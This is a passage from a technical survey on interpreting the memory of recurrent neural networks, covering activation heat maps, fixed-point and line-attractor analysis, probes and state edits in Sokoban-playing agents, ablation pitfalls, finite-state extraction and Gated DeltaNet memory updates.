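where $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at step $t$. It ranks passages by the number of units that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, and breaks ties in favour of passages with fewer additional units. If the selected phrase turns on units 4, 9 and 31, a passage that turns on 4, 9, 31 and 50 ranks above one that turns on only 4 and 9.

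Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained on newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all other noun phrases, even though they began with different words. They then computed, outside the tool, the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection. The two kinds of phrase formed separate groups. This is good evidence that the hidden state contains the type of phrase, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions depend on it. Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis of this kind.

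They also found that single units in text models rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas, so the cells that Karpathy and colleagues displayed are probably exceptions. Single units were easier to interpret in an LSTM trained on the chords of pop songs, where some turned on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

### Two-dimensional projections

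A projection turns each hidden state into a point in a two-dimensional picture, so a whole run becomes a path or a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The picture usually shows the first two directions. Another method, t-SNE, is designed to place similar states close together, but the distances between separate groups in its pictures are not reliable.

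Strobelt and colleagues found that such projections revealed little on large datasets. But the experts who tested DRLViz, a tool for game-playing agents, rated its t-SNE projection the most useful view.

### The DRLViz study

In *DRLViz*, Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) studied an agent that played a version of the video game *Doom*. It had to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order, and picking up an item too early ended the game. The agent saw only what was in front of it, so it needed memory to keep track of its progress. Its memory was a GRU with 128 units. Episodes lasted up to 525 steps.

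The main display is a heat map of all 128 units over an episode, with blue for negative values, orange for positive values and grey for values near zero. The analyst can reorder the rows, for example by how active or how stable they are. Other panels show the agent's view, its path on a map, the probability of each action and a t-SNE projection of the hidden states.

Three experts from two laboratories each spent 35 minutes exploring recorded episodes. One had designed the agent and the task, and had helped design the tool.

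Another expert began with a t-SNE cluster that covered the start of an episode until the green armour came into view. After reordering the heat map by stability, the expert noticed one unit that was blue until the armour appeared and orange for the rest of the episode. The expert interpreted it as a flag meaning "has seen the green armour", then looked at the same unit in other episodes.

| Armour in view at the start | Colour of the unit |
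|---|---|
| Red | Blue, then orange once the green armour came into view |
| None | Grey at the start |
| Green | Orange throughout |

A simple flag for the green armour should have had the same value at the start of the first two episodes, because the agent had not yet seen that armour in either. The unit's values differed, so the expert changed the interpretation to "has seen an armour". But the unit stayed orange after the agent had collected the green armour, while the red armour was still in view, so the expert added that the unit also encoded whether the agent had collected the green armour.

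The same observations also fit another interpretation: the unit could be grey when the agent has seen neither armour, blue when it has seen only the red one, and orange once it has seen the green one. The heat map doesn't show which interpretation is right, and further episodes might rule out both. With 128 rows and several ways of sorting them, some row is also likely to change at about the right moment in any one episode. A fair test would therefore use episodes that weren't used to form the interpretation.

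Two units changed four steps before the agent picked up the health pack and then kept their new values. The expert who had designed the agent found these units and took them for flags that it had collected the pack. Because the units changed before the pickup, they can't simply have recorded it. They may instead have tracked the agent's approach to the pack.

The same expert watched the agent return to a dead end and concluded that its memory had not encoded the dead end. That doesn't follow, because the hidden state could have contained the location without the readout using it.

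Jaunet and colleagues acknowledge that DRLViz may not be able to confirm or refute such findings. They describe the findings as hints for hypotheses, which researchers can study outside the tool, for example with statistics.

They are more confident that activity is a sign of use, arguing that modern training methods discourage unnecessarily large weights, so a highly active unit is very unlikely to be unused. In an experiment on an easier game, they set the less active half of an agent's 512 units to zero throughout play. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about as many health packs. This shows that the agent could manage without those 256 units, but it isn't strong evidence that activity identifies the important ones, because the published comparison doesn't include removing the more active half or a random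 half.

A picture can show how memory leads to action if the memory is small enough. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023), in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*, built agents whose memory had only a few separate states. In one task, the reward was at one of two ends of a maze, and only the starting square showed which. The agent had two memory states. A graph showed every combination of observation and memory state that the agent reached, the action it took there and what followed. The graph revealed that the agent wasted a move at the start whenever the reward was on the right. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this design suits only relatively simple tasks.

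### Different pictures, same outputs

In a linear recurrent model, the appearance of a single unit can depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose the model is

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

Pick any invertible matrix $P$ and define a new memory $g_t = P h_t$. Then

$$g_t = (PAP^{-1})\,g_{t-1} + (PB)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (CP^{-1})\,g_t.$$

This is another linear recurrent model, with adjusted weights. It gives the same output as the original for every input sequence, but the numbers in its memory are different.

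Take a two-unit model that counts alarms. Unit 1 adds up the inputs, unit 2 copies the newest input, and the output is unit 1. Now let $P$ replace the two units with their sum and their difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

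In the new model, the output is half the sum of the two units. Both memories start at zero.

| Step | Input | Original units | New units | Output of both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2 |

An analyst looking at the original model would label its units "alarms so far" and "alarm now". In the new model, unit 2 holds the number of earlier alarms, and unit 1 holds the total plus the newest input, a sum with no natural name. The two memories contain the same information, and the models give the same outputs for every input.

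Similarly, in the simplest matrix memory, $W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, applying the same rotation to every key and query changes the entries of the matrix but leaves every read $W_t q_t$ unchanged.

An LSTM has much less freedom to mix its units. Its gates multiply the cell state entry by entry, and $\tanh$ acts on each entry separately, so a general mixture would no longer follow the LSTM's equations. One can still reorder the units or flip a unit's sign by adjusting the weights to match. A GRU like the one in the DRLViz study has similar restrictions. A readable cell in an LSTM is therefore less likely to result from an arbitrary choice of coordinates, although most cells in text models still have no simple meaning.

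### Activity without influence

In the original alarm counter, neither the readout nor the next update uses the value of unit 2. Multiplying the weight that feeds unit 2 by 100 changes its values to 100, 0 and 100 but leaves the outputs at 1, 1 and 2. Unit 2 would then dominate the heat map and rank first by activity, and the top principal component would point almost exactly along it. Yet changing its value at any step would not affect the current output or any later one.

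For a linear model, adding a vector $v$ to the hidden state never affects an output if

$$C A^k v = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The case $k=0$ covers the current readout, and the other cases cover what later updates do with $v$.

Training can also produce large activity with little direct relation to the output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on an initial cue. A network that began training with small readout weights and one that began with large ones both learned the task.

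In the network with small readout weights, the top two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$, where 1 is perfect). In the other network, they reconstructed almost nothing ($R^2 = 0.005$), and a good reconstruction needed eight components. The first five accounted for 90% of the variation in that network's activity, so a picture could show most of the variation and still miss much of what determined the output.

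The two-dimensional picture of the second network was also misleading. The states moved around in the same direction for both cues, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions. Someone who saw only this picture might conclude that the network had not learned to distinguish the cues. The large components were only weakly related to the output, but they may still have helped to drive later states. Schuessler and colleagues found the same weak relation across five tasks when the readout weights started large.

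### Fixed points

Another approach is to study how the hidden state moves instead of what each unit means. A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged. Fixed points don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because if $h$ is a fixed point of a linear model, $Ph$ is a fixed point of the rewritten one. For the alarm latch, every value of the memory is a fixed point while the inputs are quiet, so the latch can keep a record of an alarm indefinitely.

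In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed a way to find fixed points in trained networks, including networks that update in steps.

1. Run the network and record the hidden states it visits.
2. Starting from many of these states, search for a state $h$ that minimises $q(h) = \tfrac12\lVert F(h, x) - h\rVert^2$, with the input $x$ held constant, often at zero. At a fixed point, $q$ is 0. Where $q$ is merely small, the state drifts slowly and can still serve as a memory for a while.
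3. Near each point found, approximate the network by a linear one, using the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old.

A small disturbance fades in directions where the eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude below 1, grows where the magnitude is above 1, and persists where it is close to 1.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the latest pulse on its own input. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, which draw in nearby states, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles, which attract the state from most directions but push it away along one. The other two had no obvious function.

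Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network used the saddles to change a bit by gradually increasing the strength of one input pulse. The state passed closer to a saddle each time, then crossed to the attractor for the new combination. In this network, the analysis explains how the memory holds an output between pulses and how a pulse changes it. They describe their tasks as "intentionally simple" and say it remains to be seen whether the method helps with more complex ones.

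### Line attractors in sentiment models

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The researchers studied the whole hidden state because earlier work had suggested that interpretable units matter no more to a network's performance than other units.

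Researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, and these points lay close to a single line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the line, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words barely moved it. This line of nearly stable points, called a line attractor, ran in the same direction as the readout weights, so the state's position along it largely determined the prediction.

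An eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives a memory span of $\tau = 1/\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|$ words, after which about 37% of an effect remains. The slowest direction had a span of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had spans of about 100. By the end of an average review, which had about 175 words, about 84% of the first word's effect would remain along the slowest direction, but only about 17% along the next two.

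Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word $x$ on the state is approximately

$$r\,\ell^\top J_{\text{in}}\,x.$$

Here $J_{\text{in}}\,x$ is the immediate change the word makes to the state, $\ell$ determines how much of that change the slowest direction retains, and $r$ is the direction in which the state moves as a result. This traces how a word changes the memory and then the prediction. The computation is mostly a count of positive and negative words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar lines in four kinds of recurrent network and three datasets.

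The linear approximation was off by about 10% for a single step, and the errors accumulated over a review. When used in place of the LSTM, the linear approximations classified reviews much less accurately. The line attractor therefore describes the general mechanism well, but it can't exactly explain the prediction on a particular review.

Counting words also can't explain how a network handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state of a GRU off the line for about 5 to 10 steps. While the state is off the line, the next words affect the score differently. After "not", for example, a positive word raises the score less or lowers it.

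These movements didn't appear in the usual picture of the top two principal components. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them by looking for words that changed how the network responded to the next word. When they removed the directions involved from the hidden state at every step, the network stopped handling phrases containing those words properly but still added up positive and negative words.

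*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the general pattern for $N$ classes as a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

Fixed points can also mislead us about a network's memory. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) gave recurrent networks only random noise as input and trained them to reproduce the output of hidden Markov models, whose unobserved condition changes at random. One might expect such a network to have an attractor for each hidden condition, as the three-bit network had for each combination of bits.

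Without input, the trained networks settled at a single fixed point. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed loop, slowing down in some regions and passing quickly between them. Each slow region made a different output likely. Torre and colleagues say that the usual analysis around fixed points offers "limited insight" here, because the single fixed point doesn't explain the motion around the loop.

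The loop had slow and fast regions, defined by how long the most likely output took to change on average. In the slow regions, this took more than eight steps, and the noise determined when the state left. In the fast regions, it took fewer than two, and the state went on to the next slow region almost regardless of the noise. The position of the state therefore shows whether the next change of output is already nearly certain or still depends on future input.

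In a network trained on a model with two hidden conditions, two groups of three units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, each started the transitions in one direction. Silencing them trapped the state in its current slow region, and doubling their activity made the state overshoot the next one. Similar changes to units outside this circuit left the switching intact. These interventions are much stronger evidence of influence than the pictures of the loop, because they changed the hidden state and produced the predicted change in behaviour. However, the network had only 150 units and a simple task, so the result doesn't show that such a small group of units would control the output of a fraud or patient-monitoring model.

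## Testing whether a memory drives a decision

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a fact from a recurrent model's hidden state. A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state contains the fact, but testing whether the recurrent model used that fact in a decision requires an intervention.

### What a probe measures

Most probes are linear. The researcher records hidden states $h$ from many runs, labels each by whether the fact of interest is true, and fits a vector $p$ so that the score $p \cdot h$ is high when the fact is true and low otherwise. The result is a number that anyone can check on new runs, unlike a reading of a heat map in a tool such as DRLViz.

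A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models of sentences can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A low score is also ambiguous, because the fact may be stored in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

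The probe may also compute the fact itself. If the current input is enough to predict an agent's next action, a probe can succeed on any state that contains a copy of the input. The usual check is to train a second probe on the input alone and compare the two.

### Editing the state

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common ways to intervene on part of a network. Zero ablation sets the part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation sets it to its value on a different input.

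With a probe, researchers can intervene more specifically, changing one fact in the memory and leaving the rest mostly alone. In *Under the Hood*, an early example, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read a subject's grammatical number from an LSTM language model's state, then used the probes to adjust that state while the model processed difficult sentences. The model chose the correct verb form much more often, so its predictions depended on the information the probes had found.

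One way to make such an edit is to find the smallest change to $h$ that lifts the probe's score to a target $\alpha$. A change perpendicular to $p$ would make the edit larger without affecting the score, so the state should move only along $p$. Adding $c\,p$ to the state raises the score by $c\lVert p\rVert^2$, which gives

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

If the score is already at the target, the state stays as it is.

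Even a perfect probe can produce a poor edit. Suppose a memory holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that are always equal, and the readout uses only $a$. A probe with weights $(0.2, 0.8)$ recovers their common value exactly. To change that value from 0 to 1, the formula moves the state from $(0, 0)$ to about $(0.29, 1.18)$, so the readout receives 0.29 instead of 1. Raising the target to 3.4 brings $a$ to 1 but $b$ to 4, a pair the model never produces on its own.

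### The Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024, revised 2025), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested whether a recurrent agent keeps a plan in its memory and whether that plan determines its moves.

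The agent's network has three LSTM layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board. In each layer, every square has 32 hidden-state values and 32 cell values, so the three layers hold 192 values per square.

The most successful probe took the 192 numbers for one square and predicted which way, if any, a box would next move from that square. Other probes predicted the direction the agent would move from each square, the box it would push next, and the target it would fill next. Taufeeque and colleagues then used the edit formula to put a different prediction into the memory and counted how often the agent acted on it.

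| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of an edit | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100. The probe for the next box scored only 12 points lower than the probe for box directions, but edits made with it worked about a ninth as often.

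The best-case column shows how often at least one of three alternatives tried at a move worked. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced it because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have trapped a box against a wall. But three tries would succeed more often than one even if the agent were not avoiding traps. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 87% of the time, and the same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other rows. The best-case figures are close to these, so they add little support for the idea that the agent was avoiding traps.

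Some edits probably failed because they were incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the memory only at the square in question, so the memory at neighbouring squares still held the old plan. Strong edits could also make the agent move at random. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan. The small effect for the next box therefore isn't good evidence that the agent ignores this information.

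Decoding a plan from a network doesn't prove that the network remembered it, because the whole board is always visible in this game. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network that carries nothing from one move to the next, and a probe on it still predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5. That network must have worked out its plan again at every move.

The recurrent agent, by contrast, built on its earlier computation. When it had to wait six steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels, and its plan became longer and more accurate while it waited. When it didn't have to wait, it sometimes walked in a circle early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these circles with the same number of waiting steps, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed its original route for 30 steps or more. The circles seem to have mainly given the network time to compute.

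Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using their own agent of the same design. Their probes took as input the 32 cell values for a single square in one layer, and predicted future moves far better than probes given only the board.

They tested whether the memory drives decisions on specially built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long one began. In the last layer, this sent the agent the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. For levels where a box had two routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The random vectors were a necessary control because any large disturbance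 might divert the agent, and they evidently often did when the agent itself had two routes.

Edits to the agent's direction worked 98.8% of the time in Bush and colleagues' study and 7.1% of the time in Taufeeque and colleagues' study, but the tests differed. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a workable alternative and edited several squares, repeating most of the edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the current square on hard levels, where the alternative was often a bad move.

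### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the same network's plan from its channels, without probes. Each layer's hidden state has 32 values for every square of the board. Each of these values, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a channel, and the network has 96 channels. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel, for example, means a box on that square will move down.

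They inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty tracked future box moves, ten tracked future moves of the agent, and 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the remaining 37, eight represented the agent's immediate next action, eight marked objects such as targets, and 21 had no meaning they could identify.

To test which channels carried the plan from step to step, they reset a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the preceding observation. This removes what the channel had accumulated over many steps but keeps what the network can quickly recompute, so the resulting state is closer to those that occurred in training. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

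The path channels are the larger group, so resetting them could have done more damage just because there are more of them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also reset a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. This is good evidence that long-term plans depend mainly on the path channels, although the 10.5% loss from resetting the other group suggests that some useful memory lies outside them.

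They also edited channels directly, based on the meanings they had assigned, to check whether they could make the agent take any of the alternative actions.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the earlier probe | 82.5% |
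| Agent directions, using the earlier probe | 20.7% |

Edits to the next-action channels have the highest success rates, yet these channels are among the 37 whose stored values the agent mostly didn't need. They control the current move, but the network recomputes them at each step from the plan in other channels. An edit can therefore show that part of the state drives a decision without showing that it served as memory, so the reset and the edit together are much more informative than either alone.

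Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a representation that was "predictive, not causal", because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. The results for the agent's directions support this, since direct edits raised the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2%. For boxes, the rate rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, about the size of the margins of error, so the box probe seems to have found mostly the right representation. Anyone who had stopped at the agent probe's low score might have wrongly concluded that the network hardly used the agent's planned route.

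In some cases the researchers could follow one planned move through the memory. Suppose one box has to move right across a square, and another box later has to move down across the same square. A long-term channel holds the "down" move while a short-term channel holds the "right" move and suppresses "down" in the other short-term channels. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and "down" passes into a short-term channel, ready for use.

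The researchers also wrote unfinished plans into the network's starting memory. On a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, they marked out both routes up to two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The agent normally takes short routes because their plans connect first, but writing part of a longer route into memory can change which one it takes.

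In this network, most information passed between steps through the hidden-state values $h$ and the weights that read them, although the LSTM design would suggest that the plan was stored mainly in the cell state. Fixing $h$ at its average value at the start of every step left the agent unable to solve any level. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by 21%, and to the forget gate by under 3%. An analyst who had looked only at the cell state's direct route would have missed most of the memory's effect.

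The account of the network is incomplete. Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and similar connections between them, so the first network is unlikely to have been a fluke. An automatic method found an average of about 27 box channels and 7 agent channels per network. However, the replication compared the networks' structure, and the published ablation and editing results come from the first network.

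### Why the link was traceable

The researchers knew where to look for a plan about a particular box because each square of the board had its own place in the hidden state, and the same weights applied at every square. Nothing about the design of a fraud model's GRU indicates which of its units might hold information about a password change.

The facts to look for were also easy to define. A plan in Sokoban consists of moves in four directions, and researchers could label every recorded state by what the agent did next. In a hospital model, the corresponding fact might be "this patient is getting worse", which may have no agreed label.

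The network's small size also helped. It had about 1.3 million parameters and 96 channels, most of which had a recognisable meaning on their own. Levels could be rerun freely, so tens of thousands of edits were practical. Language models built from linear recurrent layers have few of these advantages, and researchers studying them have tried replacing single writes to the memory instead.

### Single units in a language model

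Well-chosen test inputs can show whether a memory drives a decision even if the memory isn't shaped like a board. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested a model with two layers of 650 units each. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how often the model still gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets". Guessing would be right half the time.

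Two units stood out. Number 776 mattered only for plural subjects and number 988 only for singular ones.

| Subject and intervening noun | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, plural ("the boy near the cars") | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| Plural, singular ("the boys near the car") | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
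| Singular, no intervening noun | 100% | little change | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10%. The difference between singular and plural is much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy would be, because simple damage to the network would probably have lowered accuracy on both.

The gates also behaved as expected of a memory for the subject. The input gate opened at the subject and was nearly closed by the second noun, while the forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues then looked for what controlled these gates. They trained a probe to predict how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's grammar, and used it to identify a small group of "syntax units". One of these, unit 1150, was active from the subject to the verb. It had unusually strong connections to the two number units, which would hold their forget gates open and their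 input gates shut.

The evidence that unit 1150 acts as a controller is weaker and comes mainly from its activity and connections. Silencing the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. But in the tests of single units, only silencing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance, so losing unit 1150 alone evidently did less damage.

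Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two number units almost always held the correct number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suggest that other units, which track the most recent noun, sometimes outweighed the number units.

### When something else can do the same job

The model stores a subject's number in more than one place, so the last row of the table doesn't mean that it fails to store the number in short sentences. With both number units excluded, a probe could still read the number from the rest of the network, but only until the next noun arrived. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten further units that hold the number of the latest noun. Silencing those ten together hurt the model's performance on the short sentences significantly more than silencing random groups of ten.

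The alarm latch is the simplest case of the same problem. After step 2 of both $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, its memory is 1 because of the first alarm. The table gives the output after step 3.

| Change to the run | Output for $(1, 0, 0)$ | Output for $(1, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Wipe the memory after step 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Set the third input to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do both | 0 | 0 |

Wiping the memory shows its role in the first sequence but not in the second, $(1, 0, 1)$, where the alarm at the third step fills the empty memory again. Without the wipe, that alarm wrote nothing, so the memory kept the panel lit and the alarm was only a backup. The test therefore wrongly gives the memory zero effect. SHAP avoids this error if the whole memory counts as one input, but it splits the credit equally between the memory and the alarm, so it doesn't show which was the backup.

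An ablation that leaves the decision unchanged therefore doesn't show that the memory was empty or unused. The analyst can solve this by removing the backup as well, as in the last row, but only if they know what the backup is. A network with 1,300 units has about 844,000 pairs of units to try, and there may be more than one backup.

### States the model never reaches

Successful edits can also mislead. Suppose an analyst sets the latch's memory to 2, hoping to make the stored alarm more noticeable. The memory stays at 2 while the inputs are quiet, but an alarm adds $(1-2)\times 1 = -1$, which lowers it to 1. The analyst would find that alarms lower the output, which never happens when the latch runs normally.

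An edited state can fall outside a model's normal range even if every number in it is ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's states all lie within a circle of radius $r$, with one state at the right edge, $(r, 0)$, and another at the top, $(0, r)$. Combining the first number of the right-edge state with the second number of the top state gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three widely used kinds of intervention shifted the states of real networks away from their natural range.

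Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, but it is a serious problem if it activates a part of the network that normal inputs never activate, because the edit may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four transformer language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unnatural internal states. Liu and Chen then made about 1.4 million edits and checked which successful ones depended on a planted pathway. Measuring how far an edited state was from natural ones didn't help much in identifying these edits. On prompts that tested gendered pronouns, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successful edits.

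A better test was to hold later parts of the network within their normal range and see how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well when individual units in the hidden pathway were abnormal, but was less reliable when only their combination was abnormal.

Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one type of edit's successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity, but Liu and Chen had barred that edit from using the direction most likely to be genuine. None of these models was recurrent. In a recurrent model, an edited state also feeds into the next update, so an unnatural value may fade or affect many later steps.

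The Sokoban results hold up fairly well against this objection. It applies to large probe edits, and Taufeeque and colleagues saw some of them cause random moves. But the resets kept the states closer to normal, and the connections between channels fit the same explanation.

### Replacing the memory with a small machine

Another approach is to replace the entire memory with one that people can inspect. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted recurrent agents into such machines, using a method that Koul and colleagues had published in 2019:

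1. Run the trained agent and record its hidden states and its observations.
2. Train two small networks to compress these into short codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes. If the agent gets worse, train it further to imitate its original self.
4. Run it again. Each memory code becomes a state, and each observed change of code becomes an arrow.

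Most states in the resulting machines had only one possible successor. Danesh and colleagues focused on the decision points, where the next state depended on what the agent observed. They removed branches one at a time, making the machine take the most common branch instead, and kept each removal that didn't lower the score by more than a set amount.

| Task | States in the machine | Decision points before pruning | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after |
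|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180, 172 |

All seven Atari games tested gave the same result as the first three rows. With no decision points left, the machine played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen, and used its memory only to track its position in that sequence. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole from varying starting positions, the machine still needed its observations. It mostly switched between pushing left and right according to how the pole was moving.

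At one decision point in Pong, the choice between two branches depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and removing one branch made no difference to the score. A saliency map for that point highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. It correctly showed what the choice depended on, but it also looked like evidence of sensible play.

Danesh and colleagues used versions of the Atari games without randomness, where a fixed sequence of moves can always succeed. The result therefore shows only that the extracted machines could do without the screen, not that the original agents ignored it. Koul and colleagues had earlier found that a machine for Pong needed no memory, because the current screen was enough to choose each move. In Pong without randomness, either memory or the screen thus seems to be enough, much as either alarm is enough to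 light the latch's panel.

The method also has trouble with less predictable tasks. Pruning barely simplified the Lunar Lander machine, and when Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes passed through mostly different states. They don't know whether the compression caused this or whether the agents had memorised many separate sequences.

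## Tracing single memory writes in linear recurrent language models

A linear recurrent language model adds to its memory at every token. Researchers can therefore study a single write, which is what one token adds, without editing the whole hidden state.

### The Gated DeltaNet update

The simplest matrix memory only ever adds key-value products, $v_t k_t^\top$, for later queries $q_t$ to read. When a token reuses an old key, its value therefore piles up on top of the old one. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined two remedies:

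$$W_t = \alpha_t\,W_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t.$$

The decay gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything in the memory. The write strength $\beta_t$ sets how far the new value replaces whatever the memory held under the same key. Both lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the input. If the key has length 1, reading the memory with that key straight after the update gives

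$$W_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,W_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t.$$

With a gate of 0.9 and a write strength of 0.8, reading with the same key returns 18% of the old value plus 80% of the new one. Values stored under perpendicular keys shrink by only 10%.

Mamba-2 has only the decay gate, and the older DeltaNet has only the replacement. Yang and colleagues compared the three designs at 1.3 billion parameters. When the models had to retrieve a number from a text of about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. On a simpler pass-key task at twice that length, DeltaNet did best with 98.8%, ahead of Gated DeltaNet with 91.8%, so forgetting hurts retrieval when the memory holds little that needs clearing.

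### Following one write to the output

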